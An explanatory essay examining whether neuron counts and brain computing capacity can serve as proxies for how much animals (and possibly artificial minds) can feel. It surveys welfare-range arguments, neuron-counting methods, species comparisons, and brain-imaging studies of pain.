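# Neuron Counts and Computing Scale as Measures of How Much a Being Can Feel

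## What is a welfare range, and why estimate it from neuron counts?

A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at a moment. The concept matters mainly in animal ethics, where anyone choosing between reforms that help hens, reforms that help pigs and programmes for people needs some idea of how much each kind of creature could gain. Nobody can measure a welfare range directly, so several writers have suggested using a proxy, and a popular one is the number of neurons in the brain. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million. If the capacity to feel grows with the number of neurons, a human can feel far more than a chicken can. By similar reasoning about computing scale, a very large artificial mind might feel far more than a human.

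### Range, weight and status

Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience. A toothache has negative valence, a warm bath usually has positive valence, and looking at a grey wall may have little or no valence. Intensity is how strongly pleasant or unpleasant the experience is.

Two animals can have very different welfare ranges even though a unit of welfare counts equally for both. Suppose, with invented numbers on a common scale, that a dog's welfare can run from −50 to +50 and a mouse's from −5 to +5. The dog's range is 100 and the mouse's is 10. If a sore paw lowers each animal's welfare by 3 units, curing either paw does 3 units of good, and a vet with one dose of medicine has no reason so far to prefer the dog. The difference in range matters only when suffering is severe. A dog can sink to −40, far below the mouse's minimum of −5, so relieving a dog in agony can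 do more good than relieving a mouse in agony. An animal with a wide range may still be feeling little at a given moment, as when a dog asleep on a sofa is at +2.

Moral weight, a broader concept than welfare range, is how much a being's welfare counts in a comparison with others. Welfare range and moral status can both contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity with moral status as one that matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake, and adds that some philosophers think status comes in degrees. Here, a being's degree of status means how much consideration it is owed for an interest of a given strength.

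The philosopher David DeGrazia, in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008), separates two ways in which humans might matter more than other animals. On the unequal-interests model, humans often have more to gain or lose. On the unequal-consideration model, a human interest counts for more even when the same amount is at stake. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, illustrates the difference with a human and a raccoon. If a blow does 10 units of harm to the human and 5 to the raccoon, hitting the human is worse because of unequal interests, even though every unit counts equally. If the blow does 5 units of harm to each and hitting the human is still worse, the difference comes from unequal consideration. DeGrazia treats both as models of degrees of moral status, but only unequal consideration fits the narrower sense of status used here. A difference in welfare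 range falls under unequal interests.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends unequal consideration, arguing in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that animals matter morally but have a lower status than people. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, describes one formula for this, which multiplies a being's level of well-being by its degree of moral status. Unitarians disagree with Kagan and hold that the same interest counts equally whoever has it.

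One of Kagan's examples shows how hard it is to separate moral status from welfare. A person and a mouse have toothaches of equal intensity that will last equally long, and there is painkiller for only one of them. As Allegri (2021) recounts in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status*, Kagan thinks it more important to help the person, and explains this by the person's higher status. But Kagan also points out that the person will remember the toothache and the mouse may forget it at once, so the person may lose more welfare after all, and status would not be needed to explain why helping the person matters more. A unitarian can similarly explain why it matters more to save a drowning person than a drowning mouse, since the person would lose decades of life and the mouse two or three years at most. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on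 Kagan's book, goes further and rejects two central premises of his case for hierarchy: that agency is the ultimate ground of moral standing, and that unitarianism demands too much of people.

The distinction helps prevent counting the same thing twice. Someone might put a chicken's welfare range at 1/391 of a human's based on its neuron count, and then give it 1/391 of a human's moral status because it has a simpler mind. Multiplying the two gives the chicken about 1/153,000 of a human's weight. A discount that steep may be justified, but it would need two separate arguments, one about how much a chicken can feel and one about how much its feelings matter.

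Tomasik doubts that how much an animal suffers can always be separated cleanly from how much weight people give its suffering. If people judge an animal's suffering partly by how much they care about the animal, their estimate already includes some unequal consideration. That seems right as a warning about how people arrive at such estimates. But the distinction still holds wherever there is a fact about how intense a feeling is, and the case for using neuron counts to measure welfare range depends on there being such a fact.

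### What the debate takes for granted

Most of the debate assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. Under hedonism, a welfare range is the gap between the most intense pleasure and the most intense suffering a being can have. Other theories of welfare also count satisfied desires, friendship or knowledge, and on those theories a large brain might widen the range for reasons unrelated to intensity. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver assumes that moral weight depends entirely on pleasant or unpleasant conscious states. He points out that, on that assumption, neuron counts are relevant to moral weight only if they influence how intense those states are.

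The debate also mostly assumes that the animals being compared are conscious. Whether a beetle feels anything is a separate question from how much it could feel if it did. Someone unsure whether an animal is conscious can multiply the probability that it is by the welfare range it would then have. If the probability is one in four and the range would be 0.01 of a human's, the expected range is 0.0025 of a human's. Neuron counts might be relevant to both questions, but the figures below only concern how much an animal could feel if it is conscious.

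A welfare range is also only one ingredient in judging how well an animal's life goes. The philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears set out the others in a handbook chapter on policy analysis, in which Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Public Policy, Consequentialism, the Environment, and Nonhuman Animals*, write the average well-being of a member of a species as

*u = π × δ × f*

Here *π* is the species' capacity for well-being per unit of time relative to a human's, which is close to a welfare range expressed as a fraction of the human one. The term *δ* is the average lifespan, and *f* adjusts for how well the animals are doing compared with how well they could do. Biologists and animal-welfare scientists have methods for estimating *δ* and *f*. Budolfson and Spears credit Kevin Wong, who wrote a 2016 Princeton undergraduate thesis on the problem, with showing that *π* is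 the term that is difficult to estimate.

In their example, climate change costs some species of bird a million years of life. An analyst who knew *π* for that species could put the loss on the same scale as human losses. If capacity is proportional to neuron count, the chapter's round figures of 150 million neurons for a bird and 86 billion for a human give a *π* of 0.001744. The million bird-years then represent as much capacity for well-being as 1,744 years of human life.

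### Who proposed counting neurons

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When the incoming signals push it past a threshold, it fires an action potential, an electrical pulse that runs down a longer fibre called the axon. At the end of the axon, the pulse releases chemicals that cross a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, and make that neuron more or less likely to fire. Brains process information largely in this way, so neuron count is a natural first guess at how much processing a brain can do.

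Budolfson and Spears arrived at neuron counts by analogy with economics. Economists cannot observe human well-being directly, so they accept a crude estimate based on consumption. Budolfson and Spears propose similarly estimating a species' capacity for well-being from a proxy, and they offer the number of neurons as an "overly simplistic illustration" of one. They think it might serve in a very large global analysis that groups billions of animals into a few bins such as "mammals" and "insects". For finer comparisons they would replace it with a more complex measure that might include neocortex-like neurons, stress hormones, sociality or anything else experts come to consider relevant. Their formula also has an adjustable exponent, so capacity need not rise in proportion to the number of neurons. Their companion chapter, *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies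 Comparisons*, describes the aim as a proxy that is imperfect but as good as practice allows.

The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a much wider readership in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Shriver quotes a draft in which MacAskill calls weighting by neurons "a very rough heuristic" and says he does not know whether it overstates or understates human experience. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022), the published version uses 50,000 neurons for a beetle, 200 million for a chicken and 80 billion for a human. About 25 billion chickens are alive at any one time, roughly three for every person, but on these figures they have less than one per cent as many neurons in total as humanity. MacAskill calculates that humans outweigh all farmed animals, including farmed fish, by thirty to one, but that wild fish outweigh humanity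 by a factor of 17.

The blogger Scott Alexander used neurons to compare one kind of meat with another. A cow yields about 405,000 calories and a chicken about 3,000, so a person who switches from chicken to beef kills one cow in place of 135 chickens. A cow may have a greater capacity to suffer, so Alexander also estimates how many chickens one cow should count for. He puts the cow at six times as many cortical neurons as the chicken, notes that most people would value it at about ten chickens, and deliberately rounds up to twenty. Even at twenty, beef does much less harm by his estimate. Shriver notes that the neuron figure comes from "cow-sized ruminants" rather than from cows, but the error would have to be very large to change the result. A bigger problem is that the calculation omits how long each animal lives and how badly, the *δ* and *f* of the formula above.

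Alexander hedged too, asking only what would follow if consciousness scaled with neuron number. Rethink Priorities' summary of Shriver's report lists Tomasik as another early proponent, although his essay gives arguments on both sides and he ends it undecided. These writers wanted a usable number for decisions that people were already making without one, and none of them claimed that a law connects neurons with feeling.

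### A worked example

Shriver's report illustrates how the number would help decide which of two options does more good. One option raises the welfare of 10 humans from 6 to 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other does the same for 5,000 chickens.

Each of the two scales runs from the worst to the best for its own species, unlike the common scale used for the dog and the mouse. Before adding anything up, one has to decide how much a step on the chicken scale is worth in human steps. The neuron proxy does this by dividing the human neuron count, 86 billion, by the chicken count, 220 million, which makes one human step worth about 391 chicken steps.

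The humans gain 10 × 2 = 20 units. The chickens gain 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 steps on their own scale, which equals 10,000 / 391 ≈ 25.6 human units, so helping the chickens does more good. Shriver's report gives 12.82 for the chickens and concludes that the humans should have priority, but that figure omits the multiplication by two for the two-step gain.

The chickens win by a narrow margin. The humans would come out ahead if there were fewer than about 3,900 chickens, or if there were 5,000 but the true exchange rate were above 500. MacAskill's rounder figures give a rate of 400, which still favors the chickens. If a chicken step were worth as much as a human one, the totals would be 10,000 for the chickens and 20 for the humans, while an analyst who ignored animals would not make the comparison.

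The rate of 391 can mean two things, and the arithmetic is the same for both. It may mean that a chicken's whole range is 391 times narrower than a human's, so that one step on its scale is a much smaller amount of feeling. Or it may mean that a chicken's feelings are as strong as a human's but matter 391 times less. Shriver's report is about moral weight in general and is compatible with either reading, but a neuron count gives an estimate of a welfare range only under the first.

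### Why the proxy appeals

Neuron counts appeal partly because the alternatives are poor. Standard policy analysis values animals only as far as humans do, usually by what people would pay to use or preserve them. Budolfson and Spears point out that, by this method, the deaths of billions of birds from climate change would be bad only to the extent that people minded. Even a weight of 1/391 per chicken was enough for 5,000 chickens to outweigh ten people. Shriver, who criticizes the proxy on most other points, agrees that using it would be better than leaving animals out.

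Neuron counts are also available for many species, so analysts who disagree about animal ethics can still agree on the number to put in the formula. The counts correlate to some extent with cognitive abilities that may matter morally. They rank familiar animals in the order most people expect, with humans first, followed by chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and fruit flies.

The agreement between neuron counts and intuition is weaker support than it seems. Shriver compares it with weighting animals by cuteness, which would also rank chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp. That ranking is not a good reason to weight animals by cuteness. Kagan's toothache case suggests another reason for caution. People who feel that a chimpanzee matters more than a chicken may be responding to the chimpanzee's capacity to feel, its status, its lifespan or its resemblance to themselves,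 and a proxy that matches their intuition could be tracking any of these.

Rethink Priorities remarks that the other advantages show only how convenient it would be if neuron counts were a good proxy. Someone still has to give a reason to think they are.

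## What does a neuron count measure, and what does it miss?

A neuron count is an estimate of how many neurons a brain contains, and for many animals nobody has a good one. Older estimates came from cutting a brain into thin slices and counting the cell nuclei visible in each. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains the main problem with this method, which is that the person counting may count a nucleus twice if it spans two slices. The error grows as nuclei get larger relative to slice thickness.

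### How researchers count

Most of the counts below come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. In *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025) describe using it on tilapia. The researcher cuts the brain into regions and grinds each one up in detergent, which dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Shaking the resulting liquid spreads the nuclei evenly, and a dye makes them glow under a microscope. The researcher counts the nuclei in a few small samples and multiplies up to the full volume to get the number of cells of all kinds. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, then shows what fraction of the cells were neurons.

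In an invented example, a region yields 20 millilitres of liquid, each millilitre contains 10 million nuclei, and 60 per cent of the nuclei carry NeuN. The region would have had 200 million cells, of which 120 million were neurons.

The method assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus and that no nuclei are lost. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals and notes that the results agree with careful counts from slices. The samples are tiny. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, each was 40 or 100 nanolitres and contained 60 to 300 nuclei.

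Differences between studies and between individuals are a larger source of uncertainty. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Their averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. If welfare range were proportional to the number of cortical neurons, one adult could have twice the welfare range of another.

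The table gives counts for nine animals. The elephant, human and ape figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) counted cells of every kind in the brains of 11 fish species, so its totals are upper limits on the number of neurons. The fruit fly figure is a rough estimate based on Brian Tomasik's remark on Reducing Suffering that he has almost a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly.

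| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Gorilla | – | about 9 billion (estimate) | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Chimpanzee | – | about 8 billion (estimate) | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
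| Chicken | 220 million | no layered cortex | Shriver |
| Brown trout, 177 g | under 101 million | no layered cortex | Estienne and colleagues |
| Tilapia, 0.1 to 33.5 g | 0.6 to 16.4 million | no layered cortex | Teles and colleagues |
| Zebrafish, 0.7 g | under 9 million | no layered cortex | Estienne and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | about 0.1 million | no layered cortex | Reducing Suffering |

Birds and fish have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals contains the cortex. People who compare "cortical" neurons across mammals and birds are comparing the mammalian cortex with the bird pallium.

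### The elephant

An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human. If welfare range were proportional to neuron count, an elephant could feel three times as much as a person, and someone choosing between an elephant and two people in equally extreme agony would have to help the elephant.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took the right half of one adult male elephant's brain, divided it into 381 pieces, counted the cells and doubled the result. They estimated that the whole brain had 257 billion neurons, with 250.7 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant has 44.8 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of about 4.2 in mammals. They speculate that the trunk explains the difference, since it is a highly sensitive limb without bones or joints and can move in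 almost any direction.

Other parts of the brain give very different comparisons with humans:

| What one counts | Elephant | Human | Elephant relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion | 3.0 |
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion | 0.34 |
| Everything outside the cortex and cerebellum | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion | about 1 |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | 65 million | 250 million | 0.26 |

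The hippocampus is important for memory and the amygdala for fear, so an estimate of welfare range based on neuron counts depends on which brain tissue matters. The estimate for an elephant could be three times a human's or a quarter of it.

One reason to leave the cerebellum out of the count comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Tomasik quotes proponents of the theory who say that the cerebellum lacks the connections for this. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that the cerebellum forms loops with the whole cortex and contributes to cognition as well as movement. Leaving it out also removes about 69 billion of a human's 86 billion neurons. For most mammals the choice makes little difference to the ratios between species, because the cortex usually has between 12 and 25 per cent of the neurons, but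 it matters more for the elephant, whose cortex has 2 per cent.

### Why brain weight misleads

Weighing a brain is much easier than counting its neurons, but weight is an unreliable guide to the count because neurons differ in size. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has a third as many neurons. Its grey matter has about 3,700 neurons per milligram, compared with about 21,500 in humans and as many as 122,000 in mice. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that the elephant's cortical neurons, including their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals.

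Shriver suggests that neurons vary so much in size because animals face different limits on weight. Birds have to stay light enough to fly, which favors small neurons. Water supports a whale's weight, so a large brain with large neurons burdens it less than it would a land animal. Several whales and dolphins have brains four to six times as heavy as a human's, and an analyst who went by brain weight would greatly overrate them. The analyst would also underrate parrots and songbirds, whose brains have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight, according to Estienne and colleagues. Some crows and parrots have as many neurons in the pallium as some primates do.

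Adjusting brain size for body size does not produce a reliable measure of cognitive ability. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain weight with the weight expected for its body size. Humans score highest, at 7 or 8, but an African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. Capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, even though the apes do better on cognitive tests.

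### Farmed fish

Farms kill tens of billions of fish a year, so fish strongly affect any calculation that multiplies by the number of animals. Their neuron counts are among the least certain. Researchers have mostly counted neurons in very small fish, while farmed carp, tilapia and salmon commonly reach a kilogram or more. Some welfare calculations have given salmon about 10 million neurons, a figure that comes from the zebrafish, which weighs less than a gram.

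The tilapia study gives some idea of how far off this may be. Teles and colleagues raised siblings in tanks of 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish and examined them at five or twelve months. The largest fish weighed 33.5 grams. Across all 80, the number of neurons rose with body length according to the formula

*N* = e^12.95 × *L*^1.529

where *N* is the number of neurons and *L* is the length in centimetres. A one-kilogram tilapia would be about 32 centimetres long if it kept the same proportions, and the formula then gives about 84 million neurons.

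That is an extrapolation to a fish thirty times heavier than any in the study, so it could easily be wrong. The trout, which had 101 million brain cells of all kinds, provides a partial check. If about a third of those cells were neurons, as in tilapia, the trout had about 34 million neurons. The tilapia formula also gives about 34 million for a fish of the trout's weight. The agreement may be partly luck, since the species are not closely related, but both estimates are well above 10 million. Under a proportional rule, one human would count for 8,600 fish if each fish had 10 million neurons, but only about 1,000 if each had 84 million.

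The experiment also raises a problem that better counts would not solve. Fish in crowded tanks grew less and had fewer neurons, although within a single tank larger fish did not have more neurons than smaller ones. Across the whole sample, the number of neurons varied 28-fold, even though the fish came from one generation of one stock. If welfare range were proportional to neuron number, a farmer who stunted his fish by overcrowding them would also reduce how much each one could suffer. That is hard to believe without independent evidence that stunted fish feel less.

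### Information-processing capacity

People care about neurons because of what they do, so Shriver thinks neuron counts stand in for information-processing capacity, the amount of information a brain can process in a given time. Unlike a neuron count, this measure could in principle apply to a machine. He takes the idea from the neuroscientists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who proposed it in 2016 as a better guide to intelligence than brain size. They wrote that horses would be more intelligent than chimpanzees if intelligence depended on absolute brain size, and that shrews would be the most intelligent mammals if it depended on brain size relative to the body.

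Adding neurons generally adds capacity, but capacity also depends on how often they fire. A brain with 1 billion neurons that each fire five times a second produces 5 billion action potentials a second, while one with 2 billion neurons that each fire twice a second produces only 4 billion. The number of synapses also matters, because a neuron with more connections can combine signals from more sources. Dicke and Roth add that speed depends on the distance between neurons, how fast a signal travels along the axon, and how fast it crosses the synapse.

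In *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven explain that energy also limits computation, because the metabolic rate of brain tissue limits how fast its neurons can keep firing. Small brains have a higher metabolic rate per gram, so they can fit more computation into each gram. Chittka and Niven still think that computing power depends mainly on the absolute numbers of neurons and connections.

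A vertebrate neuron mostly either fires an action potential or stays silent, but some invertebrates rely more on neurons that signal without action potentials. Their signals can vary in strength, so one such neuron may convey more than a yes or no. Counting a fly's neurons and a human's as equal units may therefore be a mistake, even apart from the question of feeling.

Several of these factors favor small animals. Their neurons are often closer together, so signals travel shorter distances, and their tissue can work faster. Tomasik similarly argues that small brains probably deserve more weight per neuron, because small animals are better optimized for efficiency. Large neurons may have an offsetting advantage, because their longer branches have room for more synapses. Nobody knows how these factors balance, because no current technique can measure all of them across a whole brain. One of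 the main attractions of the proxy is that neurons can be counted, but this is less useful while the capacity they stand for can't be measured.

The fish study by Estienne and colleagues shows how a count can miss an important difference. Some wrasses use tools, in the sense that they carry a shellfish in their jaws to a rock and smash it open. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain that includes the pallium, makes up 24 per cent of a wrasse's brain by weight and 15 per cent in the other fish studied, but Estienne and colleagues found no significant difference in its share of the brain's cells. The extra size comes from thick bundles of fibres that connect the pallium to a structure called the inferior lobe. Cichlids have these connections too, but trout and zebrafish lack them. The idea that the connections make tool use possible is still a guess. If they do, the wrasses' tool use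 depends on wiring that a cell count would not reveal.

The number of neurons can even increase without any change in processing. Shriver imagines a small network in which a chain of five neurons replaces a direct connection, with each neuron in the chain always triggering the next. This adds 62.5 per cent more neurons, but the same inputs still produce the same outputs. The example is artificial, because real brains tend to prune redundant cells. Extra neurons in evolved animals probably serve some function, but that function may have little to do with how the animal feels.

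### Which neurons should count

Under hedonism, the relevant neurons are those that produce valence, meaning pleasant and unpleasant states. A larger body needs more neurons for basic sensation and movement (the elephant's trunk may be an example), but there is no obvious reason why these should widen the welfare range. Shriver therefore proposes measuring only the information-processing capacity of the systems that produce valence.

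Since nobody has a full list of those systems, people who use total counts have to assume that the number of neurons in them rises in proportion to the total. Shriver calls this simplification potentially dubious. It can fail badly, as it does for the elephant, whose cerebellum grew roughly tenfold relative to its cortex. Outside the cerebellum, an elephant's brain has no more neurons than a human's.

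On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik directly compares brain tissue involved in pleasure. Hedonic hotspots are small brain regions where the right chemical stimulation strengthens an animal's response to something pleasant, such as sugar. He puts their volume at about a cubic millimetre in rodents and about a cubic centimetre in humans, which is a thousandfold difference. Humans also have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents. Tomasik uses this match to support the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's claim that humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice because they have more of the relevant neurons, neurotransmitters and receptors.

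This is better evidence for proportional growth than a total count, but the match is looser than it appears. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and volume is not the same as neuron number. In the cortex, mice can have almost six times as many neurons per milligram as humans. If the hotspots differed in density by the same ratio, a human hotspot with a thousand times the volume of a mouse's would have only about 175 times as many neurons, though the hotspots might differ less than the cortex does. The comparison also leaves out the systems behind suffering, and it can't show what the extra tissue does. A larger hotspot might produce stronger pleasure, or it might let an animal weigh more kinds of reward against each other without enjoying any of them more.

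### Do neuron counts match people's intuitions?

Another way to choose which tissue to count is to see which total best fits people's judgments about animals. Scott Alexander, in a 2019 blog post that Shriver cites, claimed that the number of cortical neurons matches intuitive perceptions of moral value across animals. Between the cow and the chicken in his meat calculation, the ratio is six for neurons and about ten for perceived value. Those ratios are close given that neuron counts differ by a factor of nearly a million between humans and flies, but the gap would matter in a decision that depended on a factor of two.

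The match is less impressive because people chose the measure knowing which answer they expected. Whole-brain counts treat one elephant as three humans, which few people accept, while cortical counts put it below the chimpanzee. Something similar has happened in research on intelligence. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that cognitive ability correlates best with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. That measure implies that an elephant has about three times the cognitive ability of a human, and after the elephant count she and her colleagues favored the cortex alone. They had a reason to exclude the cerebellum, which is its apparent link to the trunk. But once people have used the elephant to choose the measure, the elephant's sensible ranking is no longer evidence that the measure is right.

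Supporters also hope to use neuron counts for animals about which people have no clear intuitions, such as the mink, Shriver's example. But if the only support for the proxy is that it agrees with intuition, it is unclear why anyone should trust it for the mink, or in any case where it gives a surprising result. One could instead simply poll people about the value of different animals. Shriver notes that neuron counts at least rest on something measurable, and so could be used to correct people's prejudices. That would require some reason to trust the counts other than their agreement with those prejudices.

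The intuitions have doubtful origins. Shriver notes that people have long given special value to human traits. Tomasik adds that people have a stake in dismissing small brains, since life would be much harder if they had to worry about every insect they might step on. He also observes that insects seem more real to people who see them close up, and that some drone operators have called civilian casualties "bug splats" because people look as small as bugs from the air. Larger species tend to have more neurons, at least within groups such as birds or rodents. If people care more about whatever looks large, their judgments will correlate with neuron counts even if neurons have nothing to do with how much an animal can feel.

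## Do people with more tissue or activity in pain regions feel more pain?

People can say how much something hurts, so we can use their reports, rather than intuition, to check neuron counts as a measure of feeling. If extra neurons made feelings stronger, people with more tissue in the brain regions that process pain might report more pain. Researchers have used brain scanners to look for this and to check whether pain rises with activity in those regions.

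Studies of brain activity can compare the same person in mild and severe pain, or different people who receive the same painful stimulus. The first comparison cannot show whether having more neurons affects how much pain a person feels, because the number of neurons stays the same.

### Brain tissue and pain

A structural MRI scan can measure the thickness of the cortex at each point, or the density of grey matter, which is roughly the share of a small region made up of the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies. Neither measure gives a neuron count, because grey matter also contains the neurons' branches, supporting cells and blood vessels.

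Of the studies Shriver lists, a 2012 study by Erpelding and colleagues gives the clearest support for a link. It reported that people who were more sensitive to painful heat and cold had a thicker primary somatosensory cortex, the strip of cortex that receives signals from the skin. According to *Correlations between Brain Cortical Thickness and Cutaneous Pain Thresholds Are Atypical in Adults with Migraine*, Erpelding's subjects were 80 healthy adults aged 19 to 36, and the analysis covered only regions chosen in advance. In the migraine study, healthy subjects with thicker cortex in a different region, towards the side and back of the brain, also had lower pain thresholds, but people with migraine showed no such pattern.

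In *Pain sensitivity is inversely related to regional grey matter density*, Emerson, Zeidan and colleagues studied 116 healthy volunteers and found the opposite, that people more sensitive to pain had less dense grey matter in some regions. *Individual pain sensitivity is associated with resting-state cortical activities in healthy individuals* describes both findings, which conflict even within the primary somatosensory cortex. That region was thicker in sensitive people in one study and less dense in the other.

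Erpelding and colleagues measured thresholds, the temperatures at which a sensation starts to hurt, while the negative correlation was with ratings of pain intensity. Ratings are more relevant to a welfare range, which depends on how bad pain can get. That gives some reason to put more weight on the negative correlation, but later work has not clearly supported either result. *The association between areas of secondary hyperalgesia and volumes of the caudate nuclei* measured, in 121 healthy men, the size of the patch of skin that becomes oversensitive around a heated area. Its results did not fit the idea that less grey matter means more sensitivity, although the size of this patch is only moderately related to a person's heat pain threshold.

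Chronic pain is mostly associated with less brain tissue. *Brain Morphological Signatures for Chronic Pain* found lower grey matter density in patients with each of several conditions. In *Investigating brain dysfunction in neuropathic pain with MRI*, 35 patients with pain from nerve damage had less grey matter than 27 healthy people in part of the secondary somatosensory cortex. *Association between pain sensitivity and gray matter properties in the sensorimotor network* reports one exception, that women with irritable bowel syndrome had a thicker primary somatosensory cortex than healthy women. Its thickness was related to how much pain they reported when researchers stretched the rectum.

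Alshuft, Condon and colleagues (2016), in *Cerebral Cortical Thickness in Chronic Pain Due to Knee Osteoarthritis*, compared 40 patients with 30 healthy people and found that the cortex was thinner in those who had been in pain for longer. The thinning was mainly outside the usual pain regions, and thickness was unrelated to how sensitive people were to pressure. The thinning doesn't show that less tissue causes more pain, because patients also differ from healthy people in medication, exercise and mood, and pain itself may change the brain.

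Shriver cites an experiment in which 20 minutes of painful stimulation a day for eight days increased grey matter volume in several regions of healthy people's brains. The adult cortex adds few neurons, if any, so growth this fast probably comes from something else, such as larger cells or more connections. Even a consistent link between pain and tissue volume would therefore be weak evidence that pain is linked to neuron number.

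There is less evidence on pleasant feelings. Shriver mentions studies that link happiness to more grey matter in the right precuneus, a region near the back of the brain, and depression to lower brain volume. Neither finding is good evidence about welfare range. A happy person may spend more time near the top of an ordinary range, and people with depression can suffer severely, so even if their brains are smaller, there is little reason to think they feel less.

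### Activity within one person

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nearby neural activity. A stronger signal may mean that more neurons are firing or that the same neurons are firing faster, so the scans do not show how many neurons are active.

Within one person, activity in several brain regions tends to rise with pain. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* (2022), Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues scanned 101 healthy adolescents and adults while heating their skin to 47 or 48 °C. The extra degree raised average pain ratings and measurably changed activity in regions including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

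The patients with nerve damage mentioned above rated rubbing of the skin at an average of 57 out of 100 in the affected area and 11 at another site. The rubbing was the same in both places, but it activated much more of the brain where it was painful, so the activity does not depend only on what touches the skin. However, damaged nerves may send a stronger signal to the brain, and the extra activity could partly reflect that signal instead of the feeling.

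The best-known attempt to detect pain from a brain scan is the Neurologic Pain Signature, which Tor Wager and colleagues published in 2013. According to a summary from NEJM, the researchers applied heat to the forearms of 114 healthy participants across four studies and used machine learning to find a pattern of brain activity associated with pain. Shriver reports that the signature could tell whether someone was in acute physical pain with over 90 per cent accuracy.

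The signature assigns a weight to each voxel, a small cube of brain in the image. To score a new scan, one multiplies the activity in each voxel by its weight and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *a* is the change in a voxel's activity and *w* is its weight. Some weights are negative, so more activity in those voxels lowers the score. For example, suppose a signature has three voxels with weights of 2, 1 and −1.5. A scan with activity changes of 3, 2 and 1 scores 6.5. A scan with changes of 2, 2 and 4 has a larger total increase in activity but scores 0.

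Shriver takes this as evidence against the idea that more neural activity means more pain, and he is right about activity in the brain as a whole. But a defender of neuron counts could reply that some of the decreases may be side effects, for example because pain interrupts whatever the person was thinking about. The neurons that produce the feeling might still fire more when the feeling is stronger. The signature can't show whether they do, because a region can help predict pain without producing it.

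Brain activity can also change without a detectable change in pain. Hoeppli and colleagues exposed 73 people to cold at 3 °C and 0.5 °C. Brain activity differed between the two temperatures, but average pain ratings did not differ significantly. Some of the measured activity may reflect nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, rather than the experience of pain.

### Comparing one person with another

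The same stimulus hurts some people far more than others. When Hoeppli and colleagues heated people's skin to 48 °C in a brain scanner, their average pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale. An older and much smaller study, *Neural correlates of interindividual differences in the subjective experience of pain* (Coghill, McHaffie and Yen, 2003), had suggested that brain activity would explain such differences. Among its 17 participants, the more sensitive ones had larger responses in the somatosensory, anterior cingulate and prefrontal cortex.

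With 101 people, Hoeppli and colleagues could not reproduce this. No region responded more strongly in people who reported more pain. Everyone's brain showed the pain signature during the heat, but its strength was almost uncorrelated with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.002). A model they trained on their own data did little better. They also played a loud tone, and brain activity did follow people's ratings of its intensity, so the scans could detect at least some differences between people.

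With a sample of only 101, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.2, so this is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. *Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI* (Gim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of about that size. In 124 people in South Korea, the strength of the signature correlated at 0.20 with pain ratings, and a model trained on the new scans reached 0.25. Gim, Lee and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier study's data with their own tools and again found no link, so the difference did not come from the method of analysis.

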